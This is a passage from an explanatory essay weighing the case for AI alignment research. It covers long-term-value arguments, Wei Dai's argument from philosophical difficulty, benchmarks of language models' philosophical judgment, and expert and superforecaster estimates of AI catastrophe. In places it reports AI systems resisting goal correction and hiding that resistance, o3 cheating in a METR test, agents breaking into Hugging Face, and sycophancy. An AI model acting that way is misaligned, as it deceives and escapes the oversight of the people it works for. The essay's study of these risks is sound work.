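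f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

Here f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. If the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent a century afterwards, S is about 1,000 centuries, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries in all. The figure falls to 2.8 if the danger lasts for ten centuries, and back to 0.1 if it lasts for fifty, because humanity would then almost certainly die out before reaching safety whatever anyone did today.

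So the danger has to end soon, and the risk after that has to be very low. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds them all weak.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, and Thorstad asks how much that could reduce the risk of extinction. For instance, if all nations acted together, a country with a twentieth of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to protect, and might take extinction twenty times as seriously. That would help, but the risk has to fall by a much larger factor.

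The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise reason. As people grow richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less and their lives more, so they should spend more on safety. He proves that, under certain conditions, the best policy drives existential risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas most people who worry about existential risk are worried about new technology. Research meant to make people safer can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. Governments may also not follow the best policy, especially when each would rather let another country pay.

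Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates the existential risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for all existential risks together. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from an AI able to take over the Earth.

These objections show that nobody should be confident that the danger will pass, but even a small chance that it will is enough to change the result. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that, after two dangerous centuries, the risk will fall to one in a million per century. If it does fall, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16,000 centuries. Multiplying that by 1 percent gives 160 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk never falls. So Thorstad's argument gives a low value only for someone who is almost certain that humanity will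 never become very safe, or who refuses to let a 1 percent chance decide the matter. That refusal is hard to justify by pointing to Pascal's mugger, because 1 percent is not a negligible probability.

Thorstad also sets aside Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligent AI might end the time of perils by taking charge of civilisation and preventing every later catastrophe, saying only that the questions this raises are too difficult to address in one paper. Of the reasons to expect the time of perils to end, this one matters most for alignment research. If it happened this century, the dangerous period would be short and the safe one could be extremely long. An AI with that much power could also keep humanity under a mistaken set of values for as long as civilisation lasts, as Greaves and MacAskill fear.

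## Unsolved questions in moral philosophy

The moral-philosophy rationale starts from the worry that even an obedient AI could make its operators' moral mistakes permanent. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who did early work on cryptocurrency, has warned about this for many years and set out the argument in a short LessWrong post, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019).

### Five routes to a good future

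Dai claims that a good long-term future depends on getting the right answers to many philosophical questions that people find very hard. At first he could think of only three ways for an AI to end up with those answers. Other people later suggested two more, which would allow more time to find the answers.

| Route | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| People solve the important problems first and program the answers into AI | Philosophers have argued about ethics for more than two thousand years, and companies may build powerful AI within decades |
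| People work out how philosophical reasoning works and program the method into AI | Finding the method is another unsolved philosophical problem |
| AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or from simulations of them | It may learn their mistakes too |
| Everyone halts technological progress after AI arrives but before settling space, and people reflect for thousands or millions of years | A single country or company that refuses to stop could ruin the plan |
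| AI stays obedient to its users, and enough of them care about philosophy to get it right eventually | Too few users may care, or something may corrupt their values first |

Dai blames the failures in general on human weaknesses, competition and poor coordination. Some of the failures in the table come from his later exchanges with readers.

The most ambitious route is to program a method of philosophical reasoning into AI. Dai calls the study of how such reasoning works metaphilosophy. Mathematicians know what makes a proof valid, so they can check one even when its conclusion surprises them. Philosophers have no comparable way to check an argument that a chicken's pain matters as much as a child's. If they had one, an AI could apply it to questions that people had failed to answer.

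Relying on obedient AI looks easier, but many things have to go right. The AI must really obey, enough users must care about philosophy, their values must survive, they must keep a fair share of the world's resources, and nobody's ignorance can cause a disaster in the meantime. If each of these has, say, an 80 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent.

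Having several routes improves the odds, but less than it seems, because the same pressures threaten more than one of them. If companies are too competitive to pause for a long reflection, they probably won't wait for philosophers to finish their work either.

### How a mistake could become permanent

One unsolved question is which beings count morally. Suppose that 10 billion people one day share the Earth with a trillion digital workers, AI programs that do jobs and seem to have preferences of their own. A very capable AI must divide resources according to the preferences of everyone who counts. Human preferences get all the weight if only people count, but less than 1 percent if each digital worker counts as much as a person. The right answer depends partly on whether the programs have experiences, and nobody knows how to find that out.

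Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe one way to get this wrong. People might be biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation that were open to their ancestors. Such a bias would be no evidence that digital minds matter less, but it could still lead designers to leave them out. The mistake could then become permanent in three steps:

1. The designers tell the AI to satisfy human preferences only.
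2. The AI protects this goal. It can satisfy more human preferences if it keeps the goal than if somebody changes it, so it has a reason to resist the change. Dale and Saad warn that developers who punish the resistance they can see may teach an AI to resist where they can't.
3. Nobody with power wants a correction. People come to depend on the digital workers' labour, and developers train the workers never to complain.

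A philosopher who later showed that the workers suffer would have to persuade people who profit from not believing it. The AI might also help those people avoid believing it, since they would prefer not to.

The opposite mistake, counting workers that feel nothing equally, could be just as lasting. In that case, 99 percent of the world's resources would go to satisfying preferences that matter to no one. Bostrom called a world of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them a Disneyland without children. Anyone who tried to switch the programs off would look like a mass murderer to people who still held the mistaken view.

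A designer can't stay neutral about whose preferences an AI should count, because the AI needs some rule for this. But the designer can try to make the rule easy to change, or leave the choice of rule to a process more reliable than the designer's own opinion.

### Letting a process decide

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where these improved wishes agreed. This might correct the mistake about digital workers, because better-informed people might come to care about them. But somebody must first decide whose wishes the AI should extrapolate and what counts as an improvement. If the AI starts only from human wishes, it will protect the workers only if improved humans would want it to.

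In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel recommends that designers look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than search for the true moral theory, because people will go on disagreeing about morality. Designers might build on wide agreement about human rights, for example, or ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. This would stop one company from imposing its morality on everyone else. It is less helpful with digital workers, because designers would still have to decide who counts as a party to the agreement.

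In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from existential catastrophe and then hold a "long reflection" on what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. Dai thinks it fairly likely that people would need at least a hundred years for this. During that time, somebody would have to stop everyone else from taking irreversible steps, and an authority strong enough to do that might impose its own mistakes. If the digital workers can suffer, they would also go on suffering while people decided.

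In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drew a different lesson from the shortage of time, a situation he called "philosophy with a deadline". He suggested that philosophers and mathematicians leave some of the eternal questions to more capable successors and work in the meantime on making sure that humanity gets such successors.

Dale and Saad show why it is hard to keep moral questions out of the design of any of these processes. They study evolutionary debunking arguments, which use the origins of our values to cast doubt on those values. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Natural selection may have worked like the pill, by giving our ancestors whatever moral beliefs helped them to reproduce.

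The broadest version of the argument concludes that all our values are mistaken, which would leave designers with nothing to align an AI to. Narrower versions apply only to particular values, such as the wish for retribution or the preference for our own species. Either kind could change which process designers should use. If people think a voting rule is fair only because that belief once helped groups survive, its apparent fairness is weaker evidence that it is the right rule.

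Philosophers disagree sharply about whether debunking arguments work. Dale and Saad point out that an AI might accept one anyway. A child from a strict religious home may set her doubts aside until she has left it, and an AI that behaved well in training might likewise change its values after release. Developers could train an AI to ignore all such arguments, but this probably wouldn't last in a very capable system, and some of them may be right. If developers trained it to accept them all, it would soon lose values it ought to keep.

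Dale and Saad would rather have an AI that changes its values too little than too much, provided that people can correct it later. They suggest handing power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. An argument that converted a utilitarian member might not persuade a defender of common-sense morality, and the parliament would then do nothing. This sensibly guards against sudden bad decisions, but it would also keep the digital workers excluded for as long as enough members objected to including them. The design therefore depends on people being willing and able to replace members who are wrong.

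### Build an obedient assistant first

The main reply to Dai is that people don't need to settle any of this before they build advanced AI. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2018 that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Researchers now call this intent alignment. A loyal human assistant can misunderstand you or know nothing about ethics and still be trying to do what you want. You can correct such an assistant, ask for help thinking through a question, and change your mind. An operator with an aligned AI could leave the status of digital workers open and have the AI help investigate it.

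Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, took this view in the comments on Dai's post. He expected that researchers would solve alignment, that enough of the people overseeing AI would care about philosophy, and that the plan would "just work". But he was very uncertain, and he agreed that almost nobody was working on the problem.

Dai replied that the people in charge might not keep good values for long enough. AI companies compete for customers, so they will tend to build systems that do what users ask, including users who are reckless or don't care about philosophy. If the companies control the systems instead, a few executives gain enormous power, which could corrupt them. Someone could also use AI to change people's values deliberately. Even a well-meaning AI might change them by accident, because in a fast-changing world it would have to keep asking its operator about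 unfamiliar moral choices, and the questions might distort the operator's judgment.

Shah thought deliberate manipulation was mainly a problem of incentives, which policy might solve. To avoid accidents, a careful overseer could tell the AI about the danger, and the AI could hold back risky questions until they both understood the danger better. He accepted that concentrated power was a problem, but he thought most of these difficulties would exist without AI, and that people could work on them more easily with an obedient AI than they can now.

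Dai answered that an AI may be poor at this kind of work. If nobody has made much progress on metaphilosophy by the time AI reaches human level, the AI probably won't be able to help much either. Shah replied that if the problem is too hard for even advanced AI to help, that is no reason for people to attempt it unaided today. This is a good argument against trying to finish metaphilosophy in advance, but it is weaker against two of Dai's other points. Dai doubts that anyone could tell whether an AI was improving their philosophy or leading them astray, and he thinks that damage to people's values before they have a remedy would probably never be undone. Both are reasons to learn early how to recognise bad guidance, even if the deeper questions can wait.

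They also disagreed about whether AI will speed up technology more than philosophy. In the later comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai argued that it will, because developers can check an AI's engineering against experiments and simulations and so train it much harder. He added that companies will pay more for a better chip than for a better theory of ethics. Shah wasn't convinced that AI would widen the existing gap, since experiments are slow and the internet is full of philosophical writing. He also argued that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so there may be more room for improvement. He called these intuitions "extremely fragile and probably wrong", and he removed the optimistic line from his newsletter.

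Shah argued that, over the past few centuries, moral progress seems to have improved the world faster than new technology has corrupted people's values. He acknowledged a weakness in this argument, which is that if our ancestors' values had been corrupted, we would have inherited the result and would probably approve of it.

### How well AI does philosophy

Researchers have since begun to measure some of this. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) contains 951 criticisms of positions in ethics, decision theory, politics and other fields. People experienced with such arguments rated each criticism, and then language models did the same. Cooper and colleagues tested judgments of arguments because there is no agreed list of correct conclusions, but a utilitarian and her opponent can often agree that an objection is a good one.

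One item is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is mistaken because the premise only reports what she believes, just as saying that someone believes in ghosts doesn't imply that ghosts exist. The moral claim enters with the premise that all her beliefs are true. Three human raters gave the objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4, a leading model of mid-2025, gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

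Newer models generally did better. The main score measures how often a model ranks two criticisms in the wrong order, giving more weight to mistakes when the human ratings are far apart. Random guessing scored 0.173, GPT-4o (2024) scored 0.146 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 0.080. This gives some support to Shah's guess that models' philosophical ability will improve along with their other abilities.

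Another result supports Dai. Models that reason at length before answering have made rapid progress in mathematics and programming, but here the extra reasoning made little difference. It changed Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112 (lower is better). Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this reasoning mostly on problems with checkable answers and that the skill doesn't carry over. Their comparison is limited because one person supplied most of the ratings and a model could do fairly well by noticing which criticisms another model had written. The newest models they tested are also more than a year old.

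In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested a more active skill. One copy of a model attacks a definition with a counterexample, another repairs the definition, and the two steps repeat. Given the definition "a game is an activity done for fun", Claude Opus 4.5 offered a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself, and every human judge accepted the case. Across 60 counterexamples, however, the five judges (the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy) accepted 32 percent on average, while the model accepted 60 percent. When the model disagreed with a judge, it was nearly always more lenient.

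In longer runs with a mixture of models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, but its accuracy, as rated by Claude Opus 4.5, stopped improving after the second round. Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play for 50 rounds, so we don't know that philosophers would have done better in the same time. The human judges also disagreed with each other fairly often.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for an easier task, which is to understand theories about the nature of law and apply them in legal reasoning. A model could do this perfectly without knowing which theory is right.

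These results matter for several plans to use AI to do philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger rates current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students. One proposed plan is for philosophers to train an AI slightly better at philosophy than they are, which would then judge the next AI, and so on. This could work because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. But if a model accepts twice as many bad counterexamples as its human teachers would, it may pass its low standards on to the next AI.

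Carl Shulman proposes another plan. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition, and see which did best on questions with checkable answers. They would then trust that AI on ethics. The plan works only if ways of reasoning that succeed in physics or forecasting also succeed in ethics. Extra reasoning had a small effect in Cooper and colleagues' tests, which is a reason not to assume this, although the result may not hold for far more capable systems.

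Bentham's Bulldog is encouraged that people came to know some philosophical truths even though evolution selected them for reproduction, not philosophy. A debunker would also start from the fact that evolution selected for reproduction, but would conclude that our moral beliefs are unreliable. The two could disagree about whether an AI that people had trained to share their intuitions had learned any ethics.

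People might also reject a correct answer. An interview published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether people might filter out moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. The equality of women would probably have seemed weird to most people in 1700.

### How much has to be settled beforehand

Some of Dai's readers thought he was asking for too much. One commenter, Shmi, complained that a list of the only possible routes to success usually shows a lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had listed only the routes that he and others could think of. He argued that if people search for a long time and every approach looks hard, that is evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi agreed, and gave the example of physicists who in the 1950s and 1960s expected to combine gravity with quantum theory, and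 have made little progress since.

But Shmi also gave an example that supports the opposite view. A mathematical inconsistency in the quantum theory of electromagnetism led Soviet physicists to reject the whole approach for years. Other physicists found a way to calculate around the problem, and the theory became the most precise in physics, although nobody has removed the inconsistency. People might likewise make AI go well without answering every philosophical question it raises.

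Another commenter, William_S, suggested that a pretty good future, such as a world of happy people, might be easy to reach even if the best possible one takes a million years of thought. Dai admitted a significant chance of this, but didn't want to rely on luck. William_S concluded that the argument is a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but doesn't show that people are doomed without it.

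This seems the right reading, but even a pretty good future requires correct answers to some questions. If digital workers can suffer and there are a hundred of them for every person, the future isn't pretty good just because the people are happy. The most urgent questions are therefore those where a mistake would be both very large and hard to reverse. A later commenter on Dai's post suggested not acting on philosophical answers in irreversible ways, and accepting the loss of any benefits such actions would bring. That would greatly shorten the list of questions to answer in advance, though people would still have to decide which actions are irreversible and get everyone to avoid them.

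### Solving the visible problems first

Dai later argued that some safety research could make matters worse. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he divides problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can see and understand them. If a model explains how to build a biological weapon, the problem is legible, and the developer will probably fix it before release. Few leaders would notice an illegible problem, such as a model's inability to distinguish a good moral argument from a merely persuasive one.

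Suppose a legible problem will take five years to fix and an illegible one will take eight, and a company won't release its system until the legible problem is fixed. The system would then be in use for three years before the illegible problem was fixed. If extra funding gets the legible problem fixed in three years, that dangerous period grows to five years. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

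This depends on leaders waiting until they have fixed the problems they can see. One commenter doubted that they would, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. But OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so an obvious enough failure can cause at least a short delay. Dai responded to the doubts by limiting his claim to problems that would actually delay a release. This makes the argument sounder but harder to use, because a funder has to predict which problems those are.

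Dai also mentions a counterargument, which he attributes to Christiano, that researchers may need to solve the legible problems of present models to gain the skills for less legible ones later. Another commenter feared that solutions to legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and gave the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Some chatbots, including GPT-4o, learned to flatter their users in this way. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

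Even if Dai is right, his argument does not count against alignment research as a whole. Many executives may not understand how a model could behave well under testing and badly afterwards, so research on this possibility is partly work on an illegible problem. Some problems may also be illegible because they aren't real. One critic feared that the post would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work into navel-gazing.

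### Research or delay

Dai now seems to favour halting AI development. A comment under the 2025 post, which appears to be his, says that humanity clearly shouldn't attempt the transition to advanced AI now. He would have people look patiently for the important considerations that everyone has missed, and go ahead only when they seem to have found them. He argues that a halt is the easiest course to predict because it changes the world less than the other options.

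A delay would help with most of the routes on his list, but only if people used it well. They would not settle which beings count morally during a six-month pause. If Dai is right that people need at least a century, they would have to maintain the pause through many changes of government, and people now living could lose a great deal. A few years might be enough for a smaller task, such as learning to test whether an AI's moral arguments are misleading its users.

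The strongest argument for funding philosophical research is that so few people do it. Shah, who was more hopeful than Dai, still thought the subject could benefit from more thought. But it is hard to predict what a grant would achieve, since philosophers have no record of solving such problems on a schedule. Dai ends his list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), with some hopelessness about explaining all the problems to the people who matter. He finds one source of hope in future AI advisers who might understand them, though these advisers would need to be good at philosophy.

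The argument supports some kinds of alignment research but not others. None of the five routes works if AI ignores what people want, and the route Shah favours requires intent alignment. Someone who accepts Dai's worry should prioritise work that lets people correct an AI's values after release, stops it from manipulating them, and helps them judge its arguments. Most researchers would also count making an AI carry out its first instructions more reliably as progress in alignment, but if those instructions left out the digital workers and nobody could revise them, greater reliability would only entrench the mistake.

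## How likely is an AI catastrophe in the coming decades?

If we count only people now living, alignment research can compete with vaccines only if the baseline risk is fairly high. Suppose $10 billion of research would remove 1 percent of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion of them. If the risk is 1 percent, the research would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. At a risk of one in a million, it would save 80 lives at $125 million each, and only the small-probability rationale could justify it. Informed people have given estimates from one in ten million to 70 percent, though they were often answering different questions.

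### What AI researchers answer

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. Of these, 1,321 were asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, and individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

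AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) says the median had doubled to 10 percent, while a minority of very high answers pulled the average up to 18.3 percent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the writer Richard Hanania notes that the middle half of the answers ranged from 1 to 25 percent and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. But about three quarters of the researchers answered 1 percent or more.

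Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited to the survey replied, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. Just over half of the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. If everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower chance, the share among everyone invited would be about 5 percent. There is no evidence of a bias that strong, but nobody knows its actual size. Portfolio also reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used to select participants.

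Some of those researchers are much more worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a date. It also includes an estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people know the newest systems well, but they are not a random sample of their colleagues. Irving gave his figure in interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are overrepresented,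 according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 language models' answers to the AI Impacts question. Their agreement with the researchers' median adds little evidence, since developers train these models on text that discusses such surveys.

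### How the wording moves the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts gave different respondents different versions of its question. One version asked about human extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. This can't be more likely than AI causing such a disaster in any way at all, yet the median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for the general question. Across the versions, Grace and colleagues found that 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance. A difference between 5 and 10 percent in such a survey therefore means little, and the apparent doubling of concern by 2024 may be partly noise.

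The general question also had no deadline and included disempowerment, which many people might survive, so its answers are not estimates of a living person's chance of being killed by AI.

"Catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, asked 272 experts how severe the harm from various risks would be over five years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that they saw a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm if nobody adds further safeguards. That figure is similar to the AI Impacts median, but the study counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina's losses exceeded that amount.

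Summaries can introduce errors of their own. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, reported that its average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader noticed that the survey had instead asked what share of the panel would eventually pick "rapid" as the best description of events. Someone certain that progress would be slow might still expect 23 percent of the panel to pick "rapid".

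### Why superforecasters worry less

The Forecasting Research Institute also compares experts with superforecasters, people who have predicted geopolitical events unusually well. It brought the two groups together in a tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. It has since asked a standing panel similar questions, as its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. Both exercises defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of the world's population. The 2026 medians below come from insider.gr, a Greek news site relaying a Bloomberg article.

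| Chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by… | Experts, 2022 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 5% | 2% | 0.73% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 12% | 5% | 2.13% | 2.4% |

The institute surveyed different experts each time, so the drop from 12 to 5 percent doesn't show that any of them became less worried. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 rose tenfold, even though by 2026 there was half as much time left for one to happen.

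Even the superforecasters' numbers are far above one in a million. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 0.88 percent chance of losing at least that many by 2050 means at least 7 million expected deaths. But alignment research could prevent only some of these deaths. Besides AI that turns on people, panel members mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and AI-driven nuclear escalation, and one thought the most likely routes to catastrophe would involve human decisions.

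The experts may be more worried partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks and to spend months on a tournament about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. But superforecasters proved their skill on questions about elections and wars that resolved within months or a few years, and they have no such record on technologies that don't exist yet.

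The tournament couldn't reward accuracy on these questions in any normal way either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raises this problem with the AI forecasts, in which superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction at 0.4 percent and experts put it at 3 percent. If everyone is still alive in 2100, that would hardly favour either group, because both gave survival a probability of at least 97 percent.

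In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed strongly work through the question together, to find out whether the two groups simply misunderstood each other. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but even one of the best they found would have narrowed the gap by only about one percentage point.

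### Forecasts of AI progress

A person who expects advanced AI in 2030 may think it safer than someone who expects it in 2090 does, so forecasts of when it will arrive can't replace forecasts of catastrophe. But the arrival date does affect how much of the danger falls within the lifetimes of people alive today.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend even more on wording. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098, although the two events sound nearly the same. The date for tasks has moved earlier with each survey, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042.

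Forecasters have often underestimated the pace of AI progress in recent years. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Some newer forecasts look too slow as well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time when the survey began in 2026 took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. At that pace AI would reach eight-hour tasks in 2027, but the median expert expected that in 2030.

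Earlier generations made the opposite mistake and overestimated how fast AI would progress. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Forecasters who underestimate progress probably underestimate the danger too, but not necessarily by much. According to insider.gr, both groups roughly doubled their estimates of catastrophe when the institute told its 2026 panel to assume rapid progress. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Most of that disagreement must therefore be about what powerful AI would do, not when it arrives.

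### Turning an argument into a number

In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne address that disagreement by listing the ways humanity could survive. Either AI never becomes extremely powerful, or it does and fails to destroy humanity. Each possibility has two versions, which gives four survival stories. The paper compares the stories to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, because humanity is destroyed only if the holes in all four slices line up.

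| Survival story | Main difficulty | Invented chance that it saves us |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science is too hard | AI is improving quickly, with huge amounts of money and talent behind it | 50% |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | Everyone would have to agree, though each would gain by continuing | 10% |
| Alignment: AI's own goals keep it from destroying us | AI and people may want the same resources, and people plan to control AI | 70% |
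| Oversight: we can detect and disable dangerous systems | The more powerful the AI, the more reliable the safeguards have to be | 50% |

The last column is only for illustration. It gives each story's chance of saving humanity up to 2050 if the stories above it have already failed. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so its probability is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0675, or about 7 percent.

To bring the chance of catastrophe down to 1 percent, you would need to give each story a 68 percent chance, and to bring it down to one in a million, 97 percent. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that anyone who rules out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in these stories. That seems right for one in a million but less convincing for 1 percent, because somebody could reasonably think that each safeguard will probably hold.

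The stories may also fail together. An AI whose goals are bad enough to make the alignment story fail may also hide them, which makes oversight harder. If oversight then has only a 20 percent chance of working, the total risk rises to 11 percent. The stories also cover a longer period and more outcomes than most surveys. Cappelen and his co-authors look ahead a few thousand years, and they count humanity as not surviving if people can no longer make meaningful choices.

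The estimate also depends on how someone divides up the problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for danger in six steps: powerful AI will be possible by 2070, people will have strong incentives to build it, aligned versions will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive, some misaligned systems will seek power, this power-seeking will grow until humanity is disempowered, and that will be an existential catastrophe. If each step has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the total is 26 percent. At 50 percent each, it is under 2 percent. Adding steps makes the risk look smaller unless the probabilities rise to compensate. An estimate based on the ways humanity could survive makes the risk look bigger if it leaves one out. For example, the 7 percent above would halve if rival AI systems had an even chance of stopping a dangerous one when everything else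 had failed.

### Would AI want that much power?

Carlsmith's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that a system could find power useful without being willing to disempower humanity to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI would cause a catastrophe in this way only if it cared so little about people that it was willing to ruin them to gain power.

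Misalignment alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe is likely. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Defenders of the argument often cite Stuart Russell's story of a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours in order to test treatments. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, which refused and replied that its aim would be to reduce suffering. He concludes that language models understand instructions too well to make such a crude mistake. He also thinks that training on a wide range of situations makes a system less likely to carry a bad goal into a new one.

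An AI can know the right answer and still not act on it. OpenAI's o3 could tell that the user in METR's test would object to its plan, but it cheated anyway. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also learned from vast amounts of text. These examples weaken Thorstad's reassurance, but he is right that no known failure comes close to the indifference the argument requires.

Thorstad also examines attempts to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. In the best known, Alexander Turner and colleagues aim to show that for most possible reward functions (the rules that score a system's behaviour), an agent does better by keeping its options open, which includes not being switched off. But developers don't pick reward functions at random, and an agent can keep its options open without taking over the world. Thorstad argues that the theorem doesn't show that AI will seek power on a catastrophic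 scale.

His criticism is a good reason to assign the alignment story a higher probability. Raising it from 70 to 90 percent in the example above cuts the total risk from about 7 percent to just over 2 percent. The criticism doesn't justify lowering the total to one in a million, because showing that an argument for danger is incomplete doesn't show that the systems are safe. It also doesn't apply to catastrophes that people cause with AI's help.

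Another common reply is that people will have many chances to notice trouble and step in. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this as one of three popular arguments. The argument's strength depends on whether people use those chances. OpenAI had some before the attack on Hugging Face, but staff let the test continue after finding the agents' message board.

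### The case for less than 1 percent

Chappell's argument for caution required only a 1 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence within a decade. The commenter who rejected even that figure argued that today's models can't work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently, and that more computing power won't fix this. Most of the ideas behind these models, such as neural networks and backpropagation, are decades old, and the last major one was the transformer design of 2017. The commenter therefore thought the idea needed to overcome this limit could take a very long time to appear.

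In a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 69.6 percent said that superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. But more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Even if a breakthrough is needed, the chance of one within ten years could be 1 percent or more, especially since so many people are looking for it.

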